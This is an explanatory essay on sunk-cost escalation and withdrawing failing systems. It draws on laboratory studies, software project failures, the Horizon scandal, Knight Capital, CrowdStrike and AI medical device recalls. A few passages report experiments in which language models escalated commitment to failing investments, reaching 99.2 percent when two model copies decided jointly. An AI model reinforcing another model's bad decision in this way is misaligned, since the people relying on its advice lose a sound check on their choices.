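Sunk cost is only one of many suggested causes of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of earlier studies on what determines escalation, which researchers had been studying for over 35 years. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pools about 100 effect sizes from some 45 studies published between 1976 and 2013, all of which varied how much money people had already spent.

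The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists call moderate. If people's inclinations follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of those with the larger sunk cost lean further towards continuing than the average person without it. About 148 more results of zero would bring the average down to 0.2, by the formula that Roth and colleagues use to allow for unpublished studies.

The results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular decision. Roth and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of decision. In a utilisation decision, someone has paid for a thing in full and decides whether or how much to use it, as with the theatre tickets. In a progress decision, a project will yield its benefits only after further spending, as with the plane. The average effect was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions,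 a difference that could be due to chance.

The sunk-cost effect weakened with time after people paid for something they could use, but in progress decisions it was strongest when a long time separated the first decision from the later one. Withdrawing an AI system can involve both kinds of decision. An annual licence fee might have less influence after a few months, while a long series of repair budgets might make each new one harder to refuse. This extrapolates from studies of other goods and projects, and even there the studies with long delays may have differed from the rest in other ways.

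Familiarity with economic decisions did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect, though results from individual studies of experts were mixed. Bank employees showed the effect in a problem about a prepaid holiday, but in a study of progress decisions, people familiar with the kind of project described did not. Older participants were less prone to it than younger ones in utilisation decisions. Roth and colleagues warn that many of the pooled effects include influences other than sunk cost, especially in progress decisions.

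### Experiments with real stakes

In most of these studies, participants lose nothing by answering badly. With real money at stake, the effect sometimes disappears. Friedman and colleagues (2007) had participants sail between islands in a computer game and dig for treasure. Travelling to an island used up part of a limited budget, but most players ignored the cost of the trip when they decided whether to stop digging. In Zambia, Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold households a water-purification solution at different prices and found no sign that those who had paid more used more of it.

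Negrini, Riedl and Wibral's *Still in search of the sunk cost bias* (2020) provides the most direct comparison, because it tested the same people with hypothetical scenarios and with actual choices in an experimental task. According to Białek and colleagues' summary, participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios but a reverse effect in the task, where past spending made them less willing to continue. So differences between the people recruited cannot fully explain why the two kinds of study disagree.

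The tasks differ in several ways that might explain the different results. A game gives players fixed rules and payoffs, and they can learn from their mistakes. A player at a computer also has nobody to look wasteful in front of. Readers of the written problem about the plane have to guess how well it would sell, and may reasonably assume that a company that has spent millions on it had reason to be optimistic. Written problems also draw attention to the spending, often by mentioning it in the first sentence.

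However, real money does not always remove the effect. At an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant, customers who had paid full price ate more slices than those who had paid half. In penny auctions, where people pay for their bids even if they lose, Augenblick (2016) found the sunk-cost fallacy among bidders spending their own money. A penny auction resembles the position of a deployer waiting for a repair more closely than a treasure hunt does, because each further payment is small and success always seems possible.

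### Dropping a system too soon

People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good system. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants could base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person.

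Later work has narrowed this finding. The same researchers reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People seem to lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them err, rather than distrusting them from the start.

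An organisation may make both mistakes about the same system. A manager who bought it has a choice to justify, as Staw's students did. A nurse who was not involved in the purchase but saw the system misjudge a patient is in much the same position as the participants who watched the model err. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish the two errors and find that the effect of past experience on later escalation depends on which error the manager experienced.

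Which tendency should prevail depends on the evidence and on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a triage system misjudges 2 percent of patients when it works normally and 6 percent when it has degraded, and there is a 10 percent chance that it has degraded. If a nurse checks one patient at random and finds an error, that chance rises to 25 percent. The hospital then checks 100 other patients and recalculates from the original 10 percent, leaving out the nurse's finding. If it finds two errors, the chance falls to less than 2 percent. If it finds six, the chance rises to about 62 percent.

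Suppose also that leaving a degraded system running would cost $400,000, suspending a sound one would cost $100,000, and permanently withdrawing a sound one would cost $600,000. Suspension is then better than leaving the system running if the chance of degradation is above 20 percent, while permanent withdrawal is better only above 60 percent. The hospital should therefore suspend the system after the nurse's single error, do the larger check, and restore or withdraw the system depending on the result. If suspension cost as much as withdrawal, one error would not be enough to justify it.

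The comparison also has to include the staff who would take over from the system. If they misjudge 8 percent of patients, even the degraded system makes fewer errors than they do. Algorithm aversion is most harmful where people can see the machine's errors but nobody counts the humans' errors. The sunk-cost effect is a greater danger when errors are counted and the people responsible for the purchase interpret the results.

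### Delegating the decision to software

*Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2015) examined whether software could reduce the tendency to honour sunk costs in pay-per-bid auctions, a form of penny auction. Bidders who had invested more money were more likely to continue when it was irrational. Those who used an automatic bidding agent were less prone to this, plausibly because they had put less time and emotion into the auction. However, an automatic bidder follows instructions its owner gave before the losses began and does not judge whether the owner was right. Its closest equivalent for an AI system is therefore an automatic limit on errors rather than an AI adviser.

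An AI adviser may have learned from human writing to make judgements as people do. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In 2,000 trials, the model either made the first $10 million choice itself or inherited it, and then divided the $20 million. The table gives the average amount for the division funded first.

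| Who made the first choice | The division then did badly | The division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and moved slightly more away when it had chosen those divisions itself. This is the reverse of Staw's result. But the prompt included a statement that the model's continued employment depended on sound judgement, which may have favoured cutting losses. The task also kept Staw's setting of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised the experiment from decades of commentary in its training data.

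In a second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never endorsed the vice-president's plan to put more money into a failing division (0 of 500 trials). The results for successful divisions are harder to interpret, because the paper describes the same 85.8 percent as support both for escalation and for moving the money elsewhere.

Other set-ups produced much more escalation. Barkett and colleagues let two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before a decision. Escalation occurred in 46.2 percent of trials when one copy was the decision-maker and the other an assistant, and in 99.2 percent when the two were equals who had to decide jointly. If this holds for other models, asking a second AI system to review the first might make a bad decision more likely. The experiment had only 500 trials and used a single model, so the size of the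 effect is less certain than the finding that the arrangement matters.

In the last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and feared losing their job. On average, the model gave the division 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation, but an executive with stock options in a division has a selfish reason to fund it regardless of past spending. Because all the pressures were in the same prompt, we can't tell which of them mattered.

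More recently, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a decision-making model from the company TypeSafe. Jev chooses among given options and assigns each a probability, without writing any text. The researchers gave it an investment problem from Arkes and Blumer and a rewritten version, each with and without earlier spending. In all 2,000 answers, Jev chose not to invest. But earlier spending raised the average probability it gave to investing from 1 percent to between 6 and 7 percent in the original problem, and from 0 to about 9 percent in the rewritten one.

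A shift of this size does not change the answer when the right choice is obvious, but it could in a closer case. If Jev gave a 45 percent probability to approving a repair budget when there was no earlier spending, another nine points would turn a refusal into an approval. Nobody has shown that the shift would be that large near the middle of the scale. The shift would matter even in these easy problems if a company set its own threshold, such as having staff review any case where the probability of continuing exceeds 5 percent.

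Correct answers to well-known problems are also weak evidence that a model will answer new ones correctly. Jev answered a classic probability question correctly all 500 times but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one earlier study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs in language models and another that found the strength and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases that matter to managers and found each bias in at least some of the models. A deployer that wants AI advice on withdrawing a system would have to test the model it plans to consult on the kind of case it faces, including the spending history in only some of the prompts.

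### From students to firms

In most of the experiments, including Staw's, participants escalate by choosing to invest more money. A deployed AI system usually keeps running if nobody does anything, and stopping it takes a decision, a meeting and a signature. The laboratory tasks therefore resemble decisions about a repair budget more than decisions to leave a system on. People who receive bad news may also feel an urge to act, which Feldman and Wong (2018) link to escalation. With a running system, that urge could just as well lead to withdrawal.

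Staw's student participants could feel foolish, but they also had no promotion or customer to lose, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the career concerns that economists use to explain why managers persist with failing projects. Those concerns could make escalation worse in firms than in the laboratory, while budget reviews, auditors and colleagues who want the money for something else could make it milder. Experiments with individuals cannot show which effect is stronger, and a result from students answering in a few minutes may not apply to a committee that has worked with a system for three years.

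Real withdrawals have consequences that these problems leave out. The owner of the printing company can start using the new press without retraining anyone or breaking a contract, and no patient or benefit claimant suffers if the plane turns out badly. Leaving out these consequences lets experimenters attribute a difference to sunk cost or responsibility, but it also means that the size of the effect cannot be carried over to real withdrawals. For example, half a standard deviation on a student's questionnaire cannot be converted into the number of months that a hospital would keep a faulty triage system.

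## Field studies of failing software projects and systems that stay in service

Field studies can measure how long failing software survives, but they are less able to establish why. In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed American members of ISACA, the association that in 2026 polled its field about halting AI systems. They chose auditors because auditors see many projects and have less to lose than managers by admitting that one went wrong. A random 70 percent of the sample received a questionnaire about a troubled project that had kept getting resources after the auditor thought it should stop or change direction. The rest received one about a finished project that had gone smoothly. The survey drew 579 replies from 2,231 auditors.

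Auditors answered three questions about how common such escalation was, and the more experienced ones gave average answers between 30 and 38 percent of projects. The escalating projects continued for an average of 21 months after the auditor would have stopped or redirected them, and the longest continued for more than 21 years. The auditors classed only 23 percent as completed and successful, compared with 84 percent of the smooth projects. Still, nearly a quarter of the projects they would have stopped or redirected succeeded, some perhaps because somebody did redirect them.

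Keil and colleagues then tested how well four theories separated the two groups. Researchers had already used two of them, Staw's self-justification theory and prospect theory, to explain laboratory results. Agency theory attributes persistence to managers who serve their own interests and know more than their superiors. According to approach-avoidance theory, people persist when the forces encouraging them to continue, such as being close to the goal, outweigh those holding them back. The auditors reported whether the main decision-maker had shown signs of what each theory describes.

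| Theory | Strongest sign of escalation | Increase in the odds | Escalating projects classed correctly | Smooth projects classed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach-avoidance | Belief that the project had come too far to stop or was nearly finished | 21 times | 77% | 71% |
| Agency | Concealing or softening bad news | 7 times | 78% | 72% |
| Prospect | Citing past spending as a reason to continue | 4 times | 85% | 37% |
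| Self-justification | Fear of losing face | 4 times | 84% | 40% |

Approach-avoidance theory did best, and it held up on the quarter of the projects that Keil and colleagues had set aside for checking, where agency theory did less well.

However, the survey had no comparison group of troubled projects that were stopped promptly. People seldom say "we have come too far to quit" about a project that nobody wants to quit, so the 21-fold increase may largely reflect the difference between troubled projects and smooth ones, and it does not establish that closeness to completion made managers persist. The survey also had difficulty separating closeness to completion from sunk cost. Keil and colleagues dropped a question about having "too much invested to quit", which was meant to measure sunk cost, because the answers followed the completion answers too closely.

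For withdrawing an AI system that is already finished and in use, the agency result is probably more useful than the completion result.

Some failing projects persist because people repair one problem at a time. Keil and Mähring (2010), in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, followed a European bank's project to replace its payments system. The project first drifted because its members disagreed about what they were building. Managers then treated symptoms, for instance by replacing the project manager without resolving the disagreement. When people began to doubt the whole project, the bank's IT experts explained away the past trouble and described every alternative as riskier. The expected cost rose to about three times the budget before the IT director proposed cancelling the project. The incoming chief executive stopped work for a month, cut all inessential functions and ended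 up with a reliable system. A team that patches an AI model's bad answers one by one may also be treating symptoms, but the bank's experience shows that people can sometimes correct a failing project without abandoning the system.

### How Denver gave up its baggage system

In April 1992 the city of Denver signed a $175.6 million contract for an automated baggage system for its whole new airport. About 3,100 small carts were to carry bags between the counters, gates and claim areas of 20 airlines. Construction problems, and then the baggage system, delayed the airport past its planned opening in October 1993. In *Cutting Your Losses*, Keil and Montealegre (2000) used the case to describe four stages of de-escalation.

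The first stage was recognising the problem. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test, and they saw piles of clothes beneath the tracks. Federal agencies were already investigating the project. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely but at first insisted that the airport would not open until the baggage system worked.

In the second stage, Webb re-examined that position because the city had bonds to repay and each day of delay cost about $1 million. He began to look for the quickest way to open the airport, which was a different problem from finishing the baggage system. In the third stage, the search for an alternative, an outside consultant made it acceptable to use ordinary tugs and carts.

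The fourth stage was carrying out the exit. Webb handled it badly at first, announcing a solution without preparing the airlines. United Airlines, which had planned its operations around automation, objected and won a scaled-down automated system for its own concourse. City officials blamed the contractor and called the manual system "temporary", which spared them admitting the original decision was a mistake. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and close to $2 billion over budget.

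It is hard to tell how much of this was escalation. After the failed test, Webb may have been attached to the project, or he may have been reasonably waiting for a repair that could have taken weeks. By the time the delay was costing $1 million a day, future costs alone were a strong reason to use the carts. United's resistance looks more like a response to switching costs, at least in 1994. It kept its part of the system until 2005, when it expected to save about $1 million a month in maintenance by returning to manual handling.

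Keil and Montealegre found the same stages in Taurus, the London Stock Exchange's attempt to replace paper share settlement. Peter Rawlins inherited the project when he became chief executive in 1989 and doubted it from the start. He left it alone for three years because everyone told him it was in good hands, though if Staw was right about responsibility, he should have found it easier to stop a project he hadn't started. He acted only when outside pressure had grown and consultants reported that Taurus needed another three years. He then commissioned a second opinion from the firm that had been overseeing the project, because his board would trust that firm, and confirmed that the exchange could carry on with its existing system. He offered to take the blame, and resigned when the exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993. By then the exchange had spent more than £80 million on the project,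 and City firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it.

### Why old systems stay in service

Neither Denver's airport-wide baggage system nor Taurus had gone into service when its owners gave it up. An organisation that withdraws software already in use gives up something that at least partly works. *Why Don't Systems Die?* (Mallampalli and Karahanna, 2017) argues that theories built on failing projects therefore cannot fully explain why organisations keep declining systems. A project has budget reviews and a completion date, when somebody has to ask for more money. A running system usually has an annual maintenance budget that nobody questions, and its failure may be a slow increase in faults and workarounds.

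The best-known survey on replacing IT systems suggests that integration with other systems matters more than past spending. Furneaux and Wade (2011), in *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, asked senior IT decision-makers in American organisations about replacing one of their existing systems. Respondents were more likely to intend to replace the system if it lacked capabilities they needed, if support was hard to get, or if it was less tightly integrated with their other technology. The amount invested in the system made no significant difference.

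This result fits switching costs better than the sunk-cost effect, because a tightly integrated system is expensive to remove. But Furneaux and Wade measured intentions to replace systems, and an organisation can hold such an intention for a decade without acting on it. Attachment could also affect the other answers, since someone who is proud of a system will probably report fewer shortcomings in it.

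Governments run some of the largest collections of such systems. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining what they already have. It identified the 11 old systems most in need of modernisation. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. Agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten systems on a similar list from 2019. One obstacle was incomplete planning. In 2019, only two of the ten responsible agencies had a plan that covered milestones, the work required and what would happen to the old system.

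The British government's *State of Digital Government Review* (January 2025) estimated that 28 percent of central government systems were legacy technology in 2024, up from 26 percent the year before. The review blamed funding rules that favour new programmes over maintaining existing systems, a shortage of skilled staff, and weak incentives for leaders. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no money assigned to fix them.

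An old system can still be sound, so these figures do not count failures. They do make it likely that budget limits are part of the reason old systems stay in service.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is the till and accounting system that Fujitsu supplies to the British Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. Its faults made branch accounts appear short of money. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, liable for the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent, and some victims took their own lives.

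People at both companies knew of faults early. Testers found discrepancies in branch accounts in 1999, before the full rollout. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office kept insisting that Horizon's figures were reliable. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the first version, which ran until 2010, had not been remotely robust. The judge found that its successor was better but still questionable for several years, and that the version in use from 2017 was relatively robust.

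Switching costs cannot explain the worst of this, because the Post Office could have kept Horizon in its branches and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft without any new software. It did eventually stop these prosecutions while keeping the system. Admitting the faults earlier would have cast doubt on past convictions and on the people who had pursued them. That is a strong motive for self-justification, and also for concealment to avoid legal trouble. The public record contains much evidence of denial but cannot establish how much of the denial was sincere.

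Since the ruling, the Post Office has openly wanted to leave its contract with Fujitsu but has found it very hard. It has postponed the end of the contract four times, from March 2023 to March 2027. In 2021 it added a process for gaining access to Fujitsu's intellectual property, so that it could modernise Horizon and prepare to leave the contract, which it had signed 22 years earlier. The Stack reported in 2023 that the Post Office had decided to "pivot back" to Fujitsu's data centres after trying to move away from them.

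The Post Office's attempt to build a replacement in-house, the New Branch IT programme, also failed. Press reports in 2024 put its expected cost at £1.1 billion, up from £180 million. The Post Office then abandoned the programme and invited outside companies to bid for work worth £492 million, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. An organisation trying to escape one system can therefore escalate its commitment to a failing replacement.

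The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a public notice of a £41 million extension, gives the official reasons for staying with Horizon. Horizon combines five systems and is written in outdated programming languages, and no product on the market could replace it without significant changes. Changing supplier would disrupt service, complicate the transfer of data and require the Post Office to pay for two arrangements at once. The notice lists these extra running and exit costs under "sunk costs", but they are switching costs, since the Post Office had not yet paid them.

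The Post Office had good reason to use that argument, because procurement law allowed an extension without competition only if changing supplier was impractical. Its claim that it could not simply hand Horizon to another company was true for the five months left on the contract, but it was already looking for a company to take over the system later. The rule also did little to prevent repeated extensions, because it capped each one separately, at half of the original contract value of about £847 million. This extension added less than 5 percent of that value, but together with earlier changes it brought the total to £2.479 billion, almost three times the original.

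By late 2026 the Post Office had chosen suppliers to replace Fujitsu. The consultancy Accenture is to take over running Horizon and build the back end of its replacement, while OneView Commerce supplies the new tills (Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*). The Post Office signed the OneView contract after repeated delays (Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). In the autumn it agreed on a handover from Fujitsu in the summer of 2027, a few months after the current extension runs out. The Mirror reported that Fujitsu was in line for another £24.8 million (headline carried by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*). Horizon will stay in use after Fujitsu leaves, while branches move to the new system in phases.

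A new supplier can also become hard to leave. In February 2026 the Post Office gave Accenture a contract for other services without competition, because those services were so closely connected to Horizon and other systems that only Accenture could keep them running safely during a transfer.

*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported that by October 2026 redress for victims had passed £1.7 billion, with 87 percent of claims settled. This is far more than the cost of any single extension. But taxpayers bear most of it, and it came years after the decisions that caused the harm, so it would have had little influence on a manager deciding in 2005 whether to question the figures.

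### When reversing a change makes things worse

An organisation can decide quickly to undo a change and still fail. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The American markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the sequence of events in an October 2013 order.

Knight meant to install new trading code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, orders reaching the eighth server set off Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it no longer registered when an order was complete. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the other seven servers, which spread the fault by leaving the old function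 active on all eight. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market.

Knight's staff removed the new code the same morning. They showed no attachment to it, and the cost of switching did not keep it in place. They misdiagnosed the fault and assumed that the earlier version was safe, although nobody had checked how it would behave now that incoming orders used the old switch. The rollback was dangerous because the firm had not fully decommissioned Power Peg nine years earlier. Disconnecting from the market would have stopped the losses without a diagnosis, but the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate procedures for guiding staff in such an emergency.

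An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restoring an old model after changing the software around it. The old model may lack a safeguard that the surrounding software now relies on, or may misread instructions written for its successor. A rollback therefore needs testing with the current tools, data and permissions, even if the old model has not changed.

In CrowdStrike's 2024 failure, by contrast, the company undid the right change. CrowdStrike makes security software that operates deep inside Windows. By its own account, it released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and reverted it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The update had 21 input fields, but the software was built to handle 20, and computers crashed when it tried to read the 21st.

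CrowdStrike reversed the update in little more than an hour, which protected machines that had not yet received it. Many machines that had crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so someone had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often in person and with a recovery key for an encrypted disk. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the reversal.

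Most of the cost fell on customers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million on the disruption. CrowdStrike withdrew the update almost at once, so, as at Knight, this was not escalation. The damage was so large because customers depended on the software, but recovery was slow mainly because people had to repair machines by hand.

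OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o from its own servers. A maker of AI software that runs inside vehicles or hospital equipment may be unable to restore an earlier version remotely if the fault also disables the connection that delivers updates. Even with a hosted model, a rollback does not restore files that an AI agent has deleted or recall payments it has sent.

As a precaution, some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run an older version of its main software. That setting did not cover the type of update that failed, so they received the faulty update at the same time as everyone else. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

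## What product recalls show about delay and completion

A company can be slow to decide on a recall, and it can also fail to reach the affected products after it decides. CrowdStrike quickly decided to withdraw its faulty update, but its customers recovered slowly. Carmakers have sometimes taken years to decide on a recall. Researchers can use recall records to measure both delay, the time between the first evidence of a fault and the decision to recall, and completion, the share of affected products that are then repaired or removed.

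### Why companies recall late

Delay is harder to measure than completion because outsiders seldom know when a company first had evidence of a problem. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2017) examines recalls in the American car industry. Companies took longer to recall cars when the problem was more severe, although this link was weaker for brands with a reputation for reliability. Severe faults may take longer to diagnose, or companies may resist the recalls that would embarrass them most.

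Eilert and colleagues also found that investors punished companies for delaying recalls. Companies delay anyway, perhaps because investors can only punish delays they hear about, and the managers who waited may have left by the time they do.

*Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that cares only about profit, then tests the model's results on car industry data. Such a firm will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early, presumably because most of its sales are still to come. Withdrawing an AI system does the least damage soon after launch, before customers have built their work around it, but that may also be when its developer has the most sales to protect.

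Companies may also wait for a competitor to go first. According to the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, researchers analysed 3,117 vehicle recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73 percent came in clusters. A typical cluster lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. The researchers suggest that clustering may be one reason for delay, since a recall attracts less attention among several others. But recalls announced at random would also bunch together to some extent, and carmakers that share a supplier may discover the same defect at the same time. The figures also do not show how long each company had known about the defect before its recall.

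The speed of a recall may also depend on who issues it. *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, in strategy+business, summarises a study of the American toy industry by Hora, Bapuji and Roth. The study found that the time a company took to recall a toy was related to its recall strategy, the type of defect and the company's place in the supply chain. A developer, a reseller and a deployer can likewise share responsibility for an AI system.

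### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million small cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut down the engine and could disable the power steering, brakes and air bags. GM counted 13 deaths and 47 crashes when it published its internal investigation in June 2014, but Consumer Reports (2014) noted that some lawyers and safety experts disputed the death toll. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

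Many people at GM knew part of the problem with the switch. The engineer responsible for it approved it in 2002 although it turned too easily, and called it "the switch from hell" in an email. In 2006 he approved a stiffer version without changing the part number, so colleagues who later compared older and newer cars could not see why only the older ones failed. A product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, and lawyers failed to act on warnings that GM could face punitive damages (Insurance Journal (2014)).

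Anton Valukas, the former prosecutor who led the investigation, concluded that GM's top executives, including its chief executive, Mary Barra, did not learn of the problem until December 2013. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported that relatives of some victims doubted this. Valukas was chairman of a law firm that worked for GM, which is a reason to be cautious about the conclusions most favourable to GM's leaders.

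Much of the delay followed from how GM classified the fault. In its first internal report on the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch, GM called the fault a non-safety issue. GM staff generally thought that a driver whose engine stalled could still steer to the side of the road, according to Valukas's report, as quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014). They missed that the air bags might not deploy with the ignition off. Once GM had labelled the stalls an inconvenience, engineers could reject a repair as too expensive, and people investigating air bag failures had little reason to examine the switch.

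Nobody was clearly responsible for the decision to recall. The problem with the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", Valukas wrote, but it was impossible to identify anyone who had decided anything. Employees described a "GM nod", in which people agreed to a plan that nobody meant to carry out, and a "GM salute", in which they crossed their arms and pointed at others. Some took no notes at critical safety meetings because of the legal risk (Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*).

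This is only partly a case of escalation. The engineer may have had an earlier decision to defend, as Staw's students did, but most of the others involved had not chosen the switch and were never asked whether to keep it. The cars stayed on the road because nobody decided to recall them. A company that logs an AI model's harmful answers as a "quality issue" could leave the model in use in the same way, with each team waiting for another to call the answers a safety problem.

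### The Boeing 737 MAX between its crashes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying even after it had estimated the risk of more crashes. When a Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on the software. In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the final report of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. That is perhaps one crash every two or three years, which can make a few months' wait seem tolerable. But Boeing and the FAA had approved the design on the assumption that crews would recognise and override a malfunction within seconds, and the Lion Air crash had already put that in doubt. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing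 157 people, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later (Fortune (2020)).

### How many recalled vehicles get repaired

A car recall usually depends on the owner taking the car to a dealer, and many recalled cars never get there. The United States had 1,073 recalls in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA researchers put the combined completion rate for 2010 to 2014 at 67 percent. Industry figures published by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation give an average of 75 percent for about the same period.

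Completion rates fall sharply as cars get older. In the industry figures, they averaged 83 percent for newer vehicles, 44 percent for those five to ten years old, and even less for cars over ten. Older cars have often been resold, so the maker may have the wrong address, and their owners are less likely to use the maker's dealers. NHTSA now also uses a predictive model to find high-risk recalls performing worse than expected (NHTSA (2025)).

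The recall of Takata air bags tested how much completion rates could rise with better outreach. The inflators could rupture and spray metal into the car. According to *Automakers boost Takata air bag recall completion rates* (Shepardson, 2018), by the end of 2018 regulators had linked them to at least 23 deaths worldwide, and 16.7 million of the 50 million inflators under recall in the United States still needed replacing. Carmakers had repaired more than 7.2 million that year.

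Many carmakers had relied on letters and had not fully explored email, phone calls or text messages. They also did not regularly update their ownership records, NHTSA reported. Campaigns that combined several methods, including home visits and mobile repairs, had higher repair rates, and some companies doubled or tripled their completion rates (NHTSA).

Repair rates may even have depended on whose name was on the recall letter. NHTSA reported that when owners in La Puente, California, received letters with the city's logo, additional repairs occurred at roughly 2.7 to 3 times the rate in the rest of the state. Local differences could explain some of the gap, since this compares a single city with the rest of the state.

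Carmakers can at least look up vehicle registrations, whereas nobody keeps a register of people who have downloaded an open-weight AI model.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are the best-documented AI products with a recall system. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall database. Sixty of them, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled at least once. These devices had 182 recall events, with each pairing of a device and a recall number counted separately. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 events.

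Seventy-nine of the events, or 43 percent, occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the proportion reported for all devices cleared by the same route. This interval starts when the FDA clears the device, so it does not measure delay as defined here. An early recall may mean that testing before sale was poor, that monitoring after sale was good, or both. When the study ended, 108 events (59 percent) were unresolved, meaning the FDA had not closed them, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. Some of the devices involved may already have been repaired.

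Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be responsible. Larger companies may also have more devices in use and better systems for reporting faults. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

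A follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link with clinical evidence. It examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
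| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of this threefold difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Testing before sale may still reduce recalls, but 43 recalled devices are too few to establish by how much.

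The type of product made a larger difference. Twelve percent of devices that combined hardware and software had been recalled, compared with 2 percent of those that were software alone. Software may have a lower recall rate because it has no parts to break and is therefore safer. Its makers may also fix faults through ordinary updates that are not labelled as recalls, which Lee and colleagues name as a gap in their data.

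Reports of usage problems, in which people did not use a device as its maker expected, were also associated with a higher risk of recall. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 had been recalled. Better code may not fix these problems.

### Recalls by remote update

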